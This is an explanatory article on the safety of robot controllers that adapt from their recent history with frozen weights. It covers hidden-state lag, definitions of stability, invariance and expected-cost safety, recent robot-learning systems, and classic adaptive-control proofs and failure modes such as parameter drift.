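# Safety of controllers that adapt in context during physical deployment

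## What is a controller that adapts in context, and what would make it safe?

A controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into motor commands, often fifty or more times a second. In many recent robots, the controller is a neural network. Engineers train it and then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these networks still adapt in context, which means their behaviour changes while their weights stay the same. They keep a record of what the robot has recently sensed and done, and the same weights produce different commands when the record differs. In *RMA* (2021), researchers threw a 5 kg payload onto the back of a legged robot while it was running. The network's internal estimate of the robot's circumstances shifted, and the knee torque settled at a higher level to carry the weight.

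Robots need this kind of adaptation because much of what affects their motion can't be seen. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) tested a robot arm with a 200 g payload that wasn't visible in the first camera image. The arm carried a cube at a mean height of 17.0 cm instead of 19.4 cm, low enough to hit the target. A method that probed the arm before each episode and compensated for the load raised the height to 19.0 cm. Successes rose from 4 in 10 trials to 8 in 10, but with so few trials the improvement could be luck.

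When a robot adapts in context, its response to a situation depends on what it experienced beforehand. A test in one situation therefore gives little evidence of how the robot will behave in the same situation after a different history, which complicates every attempt to prove, test or certify its safety.

### The loop and its memory

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and the function that chooses its commands the policy. The two form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's input. The plant has a state x, which includes positions, velocities, and quantities that the sensors might not measure directly, such as the mass in the gripper. The policy receives only an observation o = c(x) and returns an action a.

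A policy without memory is a function of the observation alone. An adapting policy has a second input, the hidden state h, which summarises the history of past observations and actions (and rewards and costs, where the robot receives them):

a = π(o, h)

h′ = g(h, o, a)

The prime marks the next time step. In a recurrent network, h is a vector of numbers and the update g is learned. In a network that reads a context window, h is the stored raw history, and g only appends the latest step and drops the oldest when the window is full.

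A network can learn by changing h alone. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 short gambling games, each with two slot machines of unknown odds. They then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new games. It still learned within each game which machine to favour, and it did better than two standard algorithms designed for the task but somewhat worse than the theoretical optimum. When they removed the reward signal from its input, it played at chance level.

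Now put the policy and the plant together. If the plant obeys x′ = f(x, a), substitution gives

x′ = f(x, π(c(x), h))

h′ = g(h, c(x), π(c(x), h))

Apart from noise and outside disturbances, only x and h vary on the right-hand side, since the weights are constants inside π and g. The pair (x, h), called the extended state, therefore determines its own next value, much as a pendulum's angle and speed determine where it swings next. The rules of the system stay fixed, but its state includes h, which can't be seen by looking at the robot.

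This view of adaptation predates neural-network controllers. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces to 1957 the definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Those parameters are a hidden state whose update rule an engineer wrote by hand. For recurrent networks, *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) explicitly joins the plant's state and the network's hidden state into one vector and analyses that vector.

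What follows for safety is that harm happens in x but safety is a property of (x, h). Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, make the point with a simulated car that does not know whether the person crossing ahead is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A collision is a purely physical event. Whether the car can still avoid one depends on the physical state and on the car's current belief, because the belief shapes what the car does next. In 1,000 trials, a policy that treated the likeliest type as certain failed 11% of the time. A policy that guarded against both types throughout never failed and took 6.27 seconds on average. The policy that Hu and colleagues computed over the joint state also never failed, and took 4.73 seconds. (When the simulated person broke the assumptions about how quickly the belief catches up, it failed in 3.3% of trials.)

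The larger state makes safe sets harder to compute. Hu and colleagues note that the standard exact method has traditionally been intractable beyond five continuous variables, and even Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network had 48 hidden units.

### An arm that has just let go

A small worked example shows how much the hidden state can matter. Take an arm that moves its hand straight up and down. The moving parts weigh 10 kg, and the hand has been holding a 5 kg load still at a set height. Its controller runs fifty times a second:

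a = (10 + h) · 9.81 − 40y − 40v

h′ = h + 0.2 · (m − h)

Here a is the upward force in newtons, y the height above the set point in metres and v the upward speed. The hidden state h is the estimated load in kilograms, and m is the latest sensor reading of that load. The first term holds up the arm and a load of h kilograms. The other two terms act as a soft spring and a damper, so a person can push the arm aside. The update corrects only a fifth of the error at each step because m is noisy, and a larger correction would pass more of that noise to the motors.

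Then the load slips out. The reading m drops to zero at once, but h is still 5, so the arm pushes upwards with 49 newtons more than it needs. The estimate h decays to 4, then 3.2, and reaches about 0.06 kg after twenty steps, or 0.4 seconds. Meanwhile, the hand rises, peaks about 9 cm above the set point about 0.6 seconds after the release, and sinks back.

An identical arm in the same pose, also motionless and empty-handed but with h at zero, does not move when released. The two arms would look the same on camera at the moment of release.

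The numbers are invented but the lag is realistic. On a four-legged robot whose body the experimenters altered abruptly in mid-episode, *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that the estimates converged in about twenty steps, again roughly 0.4 seconds. Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, had a quadrotor drop its payload in flight, and every controller they tried showed a sudden vertical error. The variant of their own system without a detector for abrupt changes held on to stale parameters and took longer to recover. (That system re-estimates some of its parameters in flight, so its weights are not all frozen, but the stale estimate has the same effect.)

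The problem is worse in a trained network than in the toy arm, because the network's h is rarely a single number in kilograms that an engineer can read. Designers can also make a controller depend on history deliberately. *History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels* (2026) describes two histories that bring a plant to the same state but leave different retained memories, after which a protection policy permits different actions. The designers specify the dependence in that case, whereas a trained network learns it during training and nobody has written it down.

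Studies of these networks usually start each run with a clean memory, which hides the problem. Wang and colleagues reset the internal state at the start of every episode, and Gu and colleagues assume that the hidden state begins at zero. Zhang and Xu (2026) make the same assumption in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they compute the set of states that a recurrent closed loop can reach, though they add that their method extends easily to other starting values. When an arm's load slips, the controller gets no reset and has to handle the change with a memory formed before it.

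### Fixed weights, fast weights and retraining

"Adaptation" can mean several different things, and the safety evidence that carries over is different for each. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them mainly by whether the weights change. During in-context adaptation, the weights stay fixed from the start of deployment while the history grows.

Online retraining makes lasting changes to the weights. This makes π and g different functions and the closed loop a different system, so applying earlier proofs or test results to the new system requires a new argument. The weights could formally be included in the extended state, but the "update rule" would then include the choice of training data and every decision an engineer makes about the run, so this would help little in practice.

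Fast weights lie between the two. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, in *RoboTTT*, build layers into a robot policy that contain a small model of their own, with weights W. Each new input x (here a piece of the data stream, not the plant state) triggers one step of gradient descent on a loss ℓ that needs no human labels, for instance how badly the small model reconstructs that same input:

W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W; x)

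where η is the step size. The updated small model then produces the layer's output, and the rest of the network stays as it was. The memory reaches back over 8,000 time steps, about five minutes, at a computing cost that does not grow with the length of the history. By the usual vocabulary this is learning, since gradient descent is changing weights. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) accordingly separates networks that learn in their weights from networks that learn in their activations. For a safety analysis the difference is smaller than it sounds. Training has already settled the rule that changes W, so W is a hidden state and its gradient step is one more g. The extended-state equations cover it unchanged, with a much larger h.

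According to the survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), fast weights differ from retraining because the robot discards them afterwards and writes nothing back. This difference depends on how the robot is operated, and it disappears if a technician saves the fast weights at the end of a shift and loads them the next morning. Huang and colleagues point out that an external archive of past episodes can also persist without any training, so a robot with frozen weights can still carry a bad inference from one day to the next. For the safety of a person near the robot's arm, when the memory is cleared matters more than whether it consists of weights.

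Huang and colleagues also give a practical test for where an adaptation is stored, which is to clear the recurrent state, block the retrieval of old episodes, or restore the original weights, and see which of these removes the new behaviour. With the toy arm, setting h to zero at the moment of release removes the 9 cm rise. But clearing the memory is not always safe. If h is set to zero while the arm still holds the load, the arm suddenly applies 49 newtons too little force, and the load drops towards whatever is underneath.

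### Three things "safe" can mean

Suppose a colleague is working beside the arm with a hand 5 cm above it, and an engineer says there is a proof that the controller is safe. The definitions in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguish at least three claims the engineer might be making.

**Stability** is a property of an equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it remain near it: the distance from it at every later step is at most γ(d), where d is the starting distance and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if this bound also shrinks to zero over time. Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases along the system's path.

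The toy arm is asymptotically stable. With an empty hand, its equilibrium is y = 0, v = 0, h = 0, and it returns there after every release. It also hits the colleague's hand on the way. The definition allows this collision and assures the colleague only that the arm will eventually settle. The definition is also local, meaning that it covers only starting points within some distance r of the equilibrium. In the extended state, a leftover estimate counts towards that distance, so just after the release the arm is 5 kg away from equilibrium even though it has not moved.

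**Forward invariance** is much closer to what the colleague wants. A set S of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. If the arm touches no one in any state in S, then an arm that starts in S never touches anyone. The toy arm rises a little under 1.8 cm for each kilogram of the stale estimate h. With the limit at 5 cm, a motionless, empty arm at its set height is therefore in S only if h is below about 2.8 kg.

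Just before the release, the arm is holding its 5 kg load still and violates no constraint. But if the grip can slip at any time, this state is already outside S, because this controller will strike the hand when the grip slips. Schoellig and colleagues point out that, in general, meeting a constraint now does not guarantee meeting it later, since some permitted states lead unavoidably to violations. To fix this, the designer has to limit the load, move the person, or speed up the memory and accept the noise.

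So "never" holds only if the model is right, the arm starts inside S, and the list of disturbances includes what actually happens. Somebody decided whether to put a slipping grip on that list, and most of the guarantee's value depends on that decision. A controller can also provide invariance without stability. For example, an arm that swings forever within 4 cm of its set point stays within the limit but never settles. However, the states whose Lyapunov value lies below a given level form an invariant set, so if all of them keep the arm clear of the person, the stability proof establishes both properties.

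**Expected cost below a budget** is a common requirement in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error. Each harmful event carries a cost c, and the average total cost must stay within a budget d, written E[Σc] ≤ d. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as giving up strict invariance in exchange for guarantees about probabilities or averages. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adopts this requirement for policies that adapt with frozen weights. It applies the budget to each test episode separately, including the early ones, because such a policy is still exploring its task during deployment and good final behaviour does not excuse earlier harm.

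Of the three, this protects the colleague least at any single moment. Suppose each contact costs 1, one lift and release counts as an episode, and the budget is 0.01. An arm that makes a thousand lifts a day may then strike someone ten times a day and stay within its guarantee. The average also hides how severe each contact is. If the cost is the force of the contact, a 500-newton blow once in a hundred releases counts the same as a 5-newton brush every time. One reason to accept such a guarantee is that ruling out every violation may be impossible, or may leave a robot too cautious to be useful. The average becomes a guarantee about each release only if the budget is zero and costs cannot be negative.

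## How do present robots adapt from their recent history?

The toy arm's memory was a single number. Real robots' memories range from eight numbers summarising the last half-second of walking to files of written lessons kept after the task ends. A longer memory lets a robot handle more situations, but it also gives a wrong entry more time to affect how the robot moves.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two uses of a robot's memory. A robot can learn from its interaction history how its body and surroundings behave, as when contact during an assembly shows that a part fits tightly. It can also learn what it should do from supplied teaching, such as a demonstration or correction that gives a new order for the parts. A robot that misjudges friction performs the intended task badly, but if it misreads a demonstration, it may competently carry out a task that nobody intended.

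### Training on many tasks

One way to build an adapting controller is meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which uses reinforcement learning to train a network with memory on a large family of tasks and lets the training determine what the network stores. The slot-machine player of Wang and colleagues is an example. Duan and colleagues also published the same basic design in 2016, under the name RL².

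In RL², a recurrent network receives at each step the new observation, its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Training runs several episodes of one task in a row and clears the hidden state only when the task changes. It maximises total reward over the whole series, so it favours weights that use the early episodes to identify the task and the later ones to earn more reward from that information. AMAGO (2023) uses a transformer, which can access stored steps directly without having to compress them into one vector. Both teams worked in simulated environments, so neither reported a success rate on a real robot.

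Training adds up reward over the whole series of episodes, and this matters for safety. It can favor a crash in the first episode if the crash reveals enough to gain more reward over the next five than it lost. The per-episode budget of Moeini and colleagues is an attempt to prevent this.

### Half a second of walking

The running robot that took a 5 kg payload on its back used a more structured design called Rapid Motor Adaptation. Researchers trained it entirely in simulation, in two phases.

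In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 quantities that a real robot can't measure directly, including its load, the strength of its twelve motors and the friction of the ground. One network compresses them into eight numbers, z. Reinforcement learning trains a second network, the base policy, to make the robot walk, given its current state, its previous action and z.

In the second phase, a third network, the adaptation module, learns to predict z without the privileged information, using the last 50 states and actions, which cover 0.5 seconds. This can work because a joint rarely moves exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on friction, load and other physical properties. The true z is available in simulation, so training minimises the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the module's estimate.

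The researchers had the simulated robot walk using the module's own estimates of z, which were poor at first, and repeatedly trained the module on the resulting motion. If the robot had walked with the true z, the training data would have included only smooth walking and no stumbles. This method addresses the closed-loop problem directly, because on a real robot a bad estimate changes the motion, and the changed motion is the module's next input.

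On the robot, the base policy acts 100 times a second, but the module updates its estimate only ten times a second. The memory holds nothing more than about 0.6 seconds old, so an older error can affect what the robot does only through the position in which it left the robot.

*RMA* reports tests on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. The robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs, walked down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70%, and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%. It also carried up to 12 kg, although the training loads only went up to 6 kg. The samples are small, with five trials for each indoor test. With the adaptation module switched off, the loaded robot mostly stayed upright but didn't move forward.

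The simulated test is more informative about lag because it redrew the hidden parameters with a 1% chance at every step, or about once a second, which often left the estimate out of date. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 52.1% without the module and 76.2% for a policy that always received the true z. Stale and mistaken estimates together therefore lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points in that test.

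A version that directly estimated the 17 physical quantities had a success rate of only 56.5%. The researchers argue that z doesn't need to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. This helps the robot walk but makes oversight harder, because an engineer can't check the eight numbers in z, which have no units.

The two-phase recipe also requires someone to choose, between phases, which version of the base policy to freeze. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, remove this step by training both parts at once. An expert policy receives the true parameters, and an adapter policy learns to reproduce the expert's internal summary from the last 50 observations and actions while that summary is still changing. The adapter chooses the robot's actions during training, so the training data include the results of its own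 errors.

SPARC was tested in wind-perturbed simulations and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, which has about 500 cars. The most unusual fifth of the cars were held out for testing. On the long Nürburgring track, SPARC finished a lap with 89% of these unfamiliar cars, compared with 78% for the two-phase method. On a shorter track, the rates were 98% and 97%. Tests on physical robots were left to future work.

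One comparison policy received each car's true specifications, so it had nothing to estimate. On two of the three tracks, it finished laps with a smaller share of unfamiliar cars than a policy with neither specifications nor memory (91% against 95% on one track, 85% against 100% on the other), though it did better than that policy on the Nürburgring. It probably did worse on the two tracks because a network can respond badly to correct values unlike those in its training data. So even a perfect estimator of the hidden parameters wouldn't make a policy safe on a plant unlike those it trained on.

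### Learning from a failed attempt

A robot can detect slippery ground from half a second of motion, but it can detect some properties only by attempting a task. For example, if an arm grips a bar that is heavier at one end in the wrong place, the bar tilts when lifted. The direction and amount of tilt show where the centre of mass lies.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, built a system called SCOUT around this kind of evidence. It contains a policy that chooses an action and a dynamics model that predicts the outcome, and both take the same belief vector q as an input. After an attempt, the system compares the predictions with what the sensors recorded and adjusts q by gradient descent:

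q′ = q − α∇L(q)

Here L(q) is the average squared prediction error over the attempts so far, measured on a compressed version of each outcome, and α is the step size. All the network weights stay frozen. Because the policy also takes q as input, updating q to correct the prediction also changes the next action. The training histories include random actions so that the system practices correcting itself after failures.

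In simulation, SCOUT fully opened 97% of doors within 20 steps, though the doors looked identical and differed in whether they had to be pushed or pulled and which side the hinges were on. A version that processed the same history in a single pass, without gradient steps, opened 68%. On a real uneven bar, with ten runs for each position of the centre of mass, SCOUT needed on average 1.8 to 2.7 attempts to pick up the bar, against 3.0 to 3.6 without adaptation. Pushing the bar took 2.1 to 3.7 attempts, against 4.6 to 6.1. SCOUT adapted more slowly when the bar's centre of mass lay in a range left out of training, taking 4.6 attempts to pick it up in simulation, compared with 2.3 otherwise.

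This memory is best measured in attempts, since it changes only after the robot has acted and seen the result. On the first attempt, q has the same starting value for every object. The robot needs about two attempts on average, so it typically fails once before it succeeds. This is acceptable when it is handling a bar on a table, but much less so when it is handling a pan of hot oil.

Yishu Li's thesis *Learning From History* (2026) describes an alternative called HAVE, which leaves the policy unchanged and uses past outcomes to score several proposed actions. Li proves that any scorer better than chance improves the expected reward. This guarantee applies only to the average reward, and it limits harm only as far as the reward penalises harm.

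The robot can also gather evidence before the task begins. *In-Context World Modeling for Robotic Control* (2026) tests this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The robot first makes a short series of movements unrelated to the task. The policy then takes the record of those movements as context and infers features of the current set-up, such as the camera's position. The paper reports significantly better performance than standard models from new camera viewpoints, in simulation and on real robots.

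Probing is attractive for safety because an engineer could have the robot do it in empty space with an empty gripper. But a policy that has not yet adapted generates the movements, and a probe made before the task can't detect changes that happen during it, such as somebody bumping a camera halfway through.

### Minutes of memory

Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to imitate the process of learning. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm first practises many tasks, and the researchers save its whole history on each one, from unskilled early attempts to competent performance. They then train a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of that history spanning several episodes. To predict well, the transformer must reproduce the improvement. On a new task, it starts badly and gets better as its context fills up, while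 its weights stay frozen. The original experiments were in simulation. A real robot would physically carry out the poor early actions, which the transformer is trained to reproduce.

Jiang and colleagues used a variant of this idea in RoboTTT, the NVIDIA system with fast weights. A person took over whenever the robot made a mistake. During training, the full record, including the mistakes, updated the fast weights, but the network learned to imitate only the human corrections, so it learned to follow a failure with a correction. On a toy-car assembly, this raised RoboTTT's task score by 36%. Training on the corrections alone improved the two memory-based policies in the study by 13% on average.

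RoboTTT starts every run from the same learned fast weights. The first stage of its training uses sequences of 8,000 steps, but the robot doesn't lose old information after that many steps. What it saw early in a run fades only as later updates overwrite it.

Training on longer sequences raised the average task score across three assembly tasks from 43.9% (1K steps, about half a minute) to 71.5% (8K steps). The 1K version did no better than a policy that saw only one past frame (45.6%). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the tasks. Even the shortest takes about a minute, so the fast weights kept updating for much longer than they had in training. If that is right, an adapting controller can leave its tested range by running for a long time, even if nothing in the room changes.

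In the main trials on a real two-armed robot, RoboTTT fully completed the toy car task in 9 of 20 trials, an electronic circuit in 13 of 20, and a ten-stage, five-minute robot assembly in 2 of 10. None of the three comparison policies completed the ten-stage task. RoboTTT's average task score was 79%, which means many of its failed runs still completed most of the task. The same underlying model without memory averaged 42%.

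More history didn't always help. On the toy car, giving the underlying model a single past frame lowered its score from 57% to 39.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model learned spurious correlations between past and present, a known problem in which a policy learns to continue what it was doing and relies too little on its current observations.

The same fast weights can also let a robot learn from a demonstration. After watching one video of a person assembling an unfamiliar circuit, RoboTTT built that circuit in 6 of 10 trials, while a policy with a different kind of recurrent memory never did. Everything the cameras record updates the fast weights in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it as a demonstration.

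### General models with a written record

The newest designs use general-purpose models that were not built for robots. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to robot arms in a system called GPT-Policy. Its hidden state is a document of text and images that contains the instruction, selected frames from any demonstration, sometimes the recorded arm positions for those frames, and a running log of the model's requests and their results. As the log grows, the software limits the number of old images and may replace old text with summaries.

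The model outputs a target position for the gripper rather than driving the motors directly. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles, rejects the target if the solution misses it by more than a few millimetres or about a degree, and limits speed and acceleration. After the model was shown a human demonstration, picking up a towel took an average of 77 decisions and 19 minutes, or about 15 seconds per decision. The toy arm made 750 decisions in 15 seconds.

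With no demonstration, GPT-Policy failed all three trials of the towel task and all three of a similar task with a notebook. With one human video, it succeeded in 2 of 3 on each. For unscrewing a bottle cap, the results were 0 of 3 without a demonstration, 2 of 3 with a robot video, and 3 of 3 with the video and the recorded actions. The last condition is harder to judge on a task that involved removing and reinserting a plug, because the paper gives 2 of 3 in its table of results and 0 of 3 in its text. (The text also describes recorded actions as giving the highest success on both tasks, which fits only the table.)

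Commercial developers are building the same ability into dedicated robot models. Cheng and colleagues describe S1, from the company Skild AI, as a model that learns new tasks from video demonstrations, including tasks with many steps.

GPT-Policy's log is limited to one trial. *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXP, a system whose memory persists across trials. LEXP also runs on GPT-6 Astra. A separate module extracts lessons from what happened and stores each one with the conditions under which it applies, the supporting evidence and its known limits, so that later attempts can draw on it. In one task, the robot had to move bread with tongs whose tips it couldn't see. In the first episode, it took 333 seconds to find a way to get a better view. In the next two, it moved a free wrist camera into place after 88 and 83 seconds.

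Across twelve real tasks with three trials each, Astra succeeded in 2 of 36 trials with no memory, 19 with a plain log of its interactions, and 23 with the full LEXP system. The gain from adding the log is far too large to be luck, but the further gain from the full system could easily be luck. The evidence for stored lessons is somewhat better on three tasks where Zeng and colleagues removed them separately, which reduced successes from 7 of 9 trials to 3 of 9.

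The benefit also depended on the model. On three tasks that involved picking up small objects, a log of past interactions raised Astra from 0 to 8 successes in 9 trials and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 from 0 to 4, while OpenAI's older Sol 5.6 went from 1 to 0. Changing the model therefore creates a new controller that needs its own testing, even if the memory software stays the same.

Unusually, the model partly controls what goes into these written memories. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a system in which a camera image enters the context only when the model's own code displays it. When the images exceed a limit, the software replaces the oldest with pointers to saved files, which the model can reload. The hidden state therefore includes the saved files as well as the current context, and an old image can return and influence an action long after it left the context.

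Memories can also come from rehearsal rather than the robot's own past. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), a frozen model practices a task in a simulator or a learned model of the world, writes down what went wrong, and uses those notes on the real robot. The researchers expect this to work as long as the task means the same thing in both settings. That condition does little to ensure that forces match, so a note about how hard to push could be wrong for the real object.

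### Harm during adaptation

In the clearest report of danger, Cheng and colleagues describe a robot whose two arms repeatedly collided with each other, even though conventional software stood between the model and the motors. They conclude that the existing safeguards are not enough for autonomous use, and they propose a layer that checks both arms' planned paths together and can stop the robot independently of the model. Their results table lists successes, decisions and minutes but not collisions, although they recommend that future studies report collisions and near misses.

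The walking study measured the force of the robot's feet on the ground, which is close to a measure of harm, but only in simulation. The adaptation module that raised success by 21 percentage points lowered the average ground impact only slightly, from 4.55 to 4.27 on the researchers' scale. A policy without adaptation, trained to tolerate the full range of conditions, had a slightly lower impact, 4.20. Better task performance is therefore weak evidence of gentler contact. On the real robot, the researchers stopped after two trials when a method failed drastically, to protect the hardware, so they collected the least data in the most dangerous conditions.

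The other hardware studies mostly count successes, completed stages or attempts. These counts don't cover the interval that caused the trouble in the toy arm, between a change in the world and the moment when the memory reflects it. One test by Jiang and colleagues came close to covering it. A person removed the toy car's roof after the robot had installed it, and the robot put it back in 15 of 20 trials. The natural safety measurements would be how near the arms came to that person and how hard they pressed on anything they touched, but the published results include neither.

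The effects of bad memories are also largely untested, because RoboTTT and GPT-Policy start each run afresh. LEXP carries lessons forward and gives current observations precedence over any lesson that conflicts with them. Its experiments measure how much useful lessons help, but don't introduce a false lesson to measure the harm.

So few trials also reveal little about rare accidents. The best possible result in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was three successes in three attempts, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of up to 63%. To show with the same confidence that a robot has a harmful collision in fewer than one run in a thousand, its developers would need about 3,000 runs without one. At fifteen minutes a run, that would take 750 hours, and the result would cover only the kinds of history that arose in those runs.

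## What does adaptive control theory guarantee, and under which assumptions?

A proof can cover every possible history if its assumptions hold, whereas a series of test runs covers only some. Control engineers have been proving results about adaptive controllers since the 1960s. These controllers are far simpler than the networks in today's robots, and their hidden state may be only a few numbers, so when one fails, engineers can usually work out exactly why.

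### A proof for one unknown number

The simplest case has one measured quantity x, one unknown constant a and one adjustable gain k:

dx/dt = ax + u

u = −kx

dk/dt = γx²

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. For example, x can represent an arm's distance from its target position, and u the correction. If a is positive, an uncorrected error grows by itself, as when a balanced pole starts to topple. The controller pushes back in proportion to x, and the gain k rises while x is not zero, at a speed set by the positive constant γ. The gain is the hidden state, and the third line is its update rule.

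With k held fixed, dx/dt = (a − k)x, so the error shrinks to zero if k is larger than a. The engineer doesn't know a, so the rule keeps raising k until it is large enough.

To prove that this works, pick any number k* greater than a. It appears only in the proof, and the controller never uses it. Then define the Lyapunov function

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

The first term changes at the rate x·dx/dt = (a − k)x². The second changes at the rate (k − k*)(dk/dt)/γ = (k − k*)x². Adding them gives

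dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x²

The update rule is γx² because that choice makes the terms in k cancel. Since k* is greater than a, V never increases, so x and k both stay bounded. The gain k also never falls, so it must settle at a final value. The integral of x² over all time is finite because it equals the total rise in k divided by γ. Since x also can't change arbitrarily fast, it must go to zero.

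This holds for every value of a, every starting point and every γ, with no training and no trial runs. It doesn't show that k finds a true value, and in general k doesn't. Putting k* = a into the algebra makes dV/dt exactly zero, so γx² + (k − a)² stays constant and the system moves along an ellipse. The gain ends at

a + √(γx₀² + (k₀ − a)²)

where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. With a = γ = 1 and k₀ = 0, a run that starts at x₀ = 0.01 ends with a gain of 2.0, and one that starts at x₀ = 3 ends at 4.2. The plant is the same in both. An inspector who read off the final gain would learn more about how the run began than about the plant.

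As with the toy arm, a stable system can still have a large error before it settles. On the ellipse, x peaks when k reaches a, and if k starts below a the peak is √(x₀² + (a − k₀)²/γ). The run that started at 0.01 therefore climbs to 1.0, a hundred times its initial error. Raising γ to 100 cuts the peak to 0.1, so by this measure faster adaptation is better.

The same cancellation works for much larger plants. Annaswamy and Fradkov set out the standard version, in which the controller tries to make the plant follow a reference model, a simulated system with the response the engineer wants. The error e is then the difference between the two. When the controller can measure only the plant's output, the classic proofs need four facts about the plant:

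- its order, meaning how many state variables it has;
- its relative degree, meaning how many times one must differentiate the output before the command appears in it directly;
- the sign of its gain, meaning which way a command pushes;
- that its zeros are stable, meaning roughly that holding the output still never requires an internal motion that keeps growing.

Violating even one of these assumptions can make the toy example unstable. If the command's effect is reversed, so that dx/dt = ax − u, then with a = 1 every rise in k pushes x further from zero, and both x and k grow to infinity in a finite time. Later designs relax some of the four assumptions, but Annaswamy and Fradkov note that these extensions can reduce robustness, require richer signals, or need much more computation.

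### The MIT rule

Engineers turned to Lyapunov functions because an earlier and very natural method had let them down. In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues published what became known as the MIT rule. It adjusts a control parameter θ by gradient descent on the squared error:

dθ/dt = −γe·∂e/∂θ

Gradient descent treats the error e as if it responded immediately to the parameter θ. In a physical loop the response is delayed, and Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that gradient descent can become unstable when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter is long enough.

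A small calculation shows why such failures were hard to foresee. Suppose the plant passes its input through two lags of one second each, and that the only unknown is how strongly it responds. The controller multiplies a constant command R by θ, whose correct value is 1. Once the reference model has settled at R, the parameter error p = θ − 1 obeys

dp/dt = −γR² · (p after the two lags)

The solutions depend on the roots of s(s + 1)² + γR² = 0 and decay only if γR² is less than 2. With γ = 1, the parameter converges when the command has size 1 but oscillates with growing amplitude when it has size 2. A larger command has the same effect as a higher adaptation rate, so an engineer who tested only small commands would have missed the instability. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule among the reasons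 practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

### Twenty minutes of good behaviour

A Lyapunov design has no such trouble on the plant it was built for. But suppose that something pushes steadily on the arm, such as a stiff cable. With a constant disturbance d, the toy plant becomes

dx/dt = (a − k)x + d

and dV/dt gains an extra term, xd. For positive d, V now increases whenever x lies between zero and d/(k* − a), so V no longer limits anything.

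What happens instead is easy to estimate. Once k is above a, x settles close to d/(k − a). This is small but never zero, so the gain keeps rising:

dk/dt ≈ γd²/(k − a)²

Integrating gives (k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t. The gain keeps growing without bound, though more and more slowly, which engineers call parameter drift. Meanwhile the error shrinks like (d/(3γt))^(1/3), so anyone watching only the arm sees the controller keep improving.

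On the idealised plant an enormous gain does no harm. Real motors take time to respond, so let the command pass through two lags of 0.1 seconds each before it reaches the plant. For a fixed k, the loop's behaviour depends on the roots of

(s − a)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0

With a = 1, multiplying by 100 turns this into

s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0

The loop's characteristic polynomial is a cubic with positive coefficients, so by the Routh–Hurwitz test the loop is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. This requires 19 × 80 > 100(k − 1), so k − a must be below 15.2.

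With γ = d = 1, k drifts to that limit after 15.2³/3 ≈ 1,171 seconds, or 19.5 minutes. (This estimate treats k as constant while x settles, which is reasonable because by the end k is rising by only about 0.004 per second.) By then x is about 0.066, roughly its smallest value so far. Then an oscillation with a period of 0.7 seconds starts to grow. It grows slowly at first, and may take a few more minutes to become visible if there is little noise to set it off. Because x² is positive whichever way the arm swings, the update rule can only raise k further, which makes the oscillation worse.

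A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. With d = 0.1, the failure occurs after 32.5 hours, so a ten-hour acceptance test would miss it. Faster adaptation makes the failure happen sooner. Raising γ to 100, which cut the first peak to a tenth, would also shorten the time to failure from 19.5 minutes to 12 seconds or less.

### The example of Rohrs and colleagues

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) demonstrated this kind of failure in the leading algorithms of the time in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. In their example, the designer assumes the plant is a simple one-second lag, but the simulated plant also contains a heavily damped component about fifteen times faster, of a kind designers normally ignore. The controller adjusts two gains, one on the plant's output and one on the command.

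With the command at zero and a constant disturbance of 3, the output settled at a small error and stayed there for a long time while the feedback gain grew, and then the system became unstable. They found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance that remains in the output. The toy formula has the same inverse-square dependence on d. They also stress that any lasting disturbance is harmful, however small.

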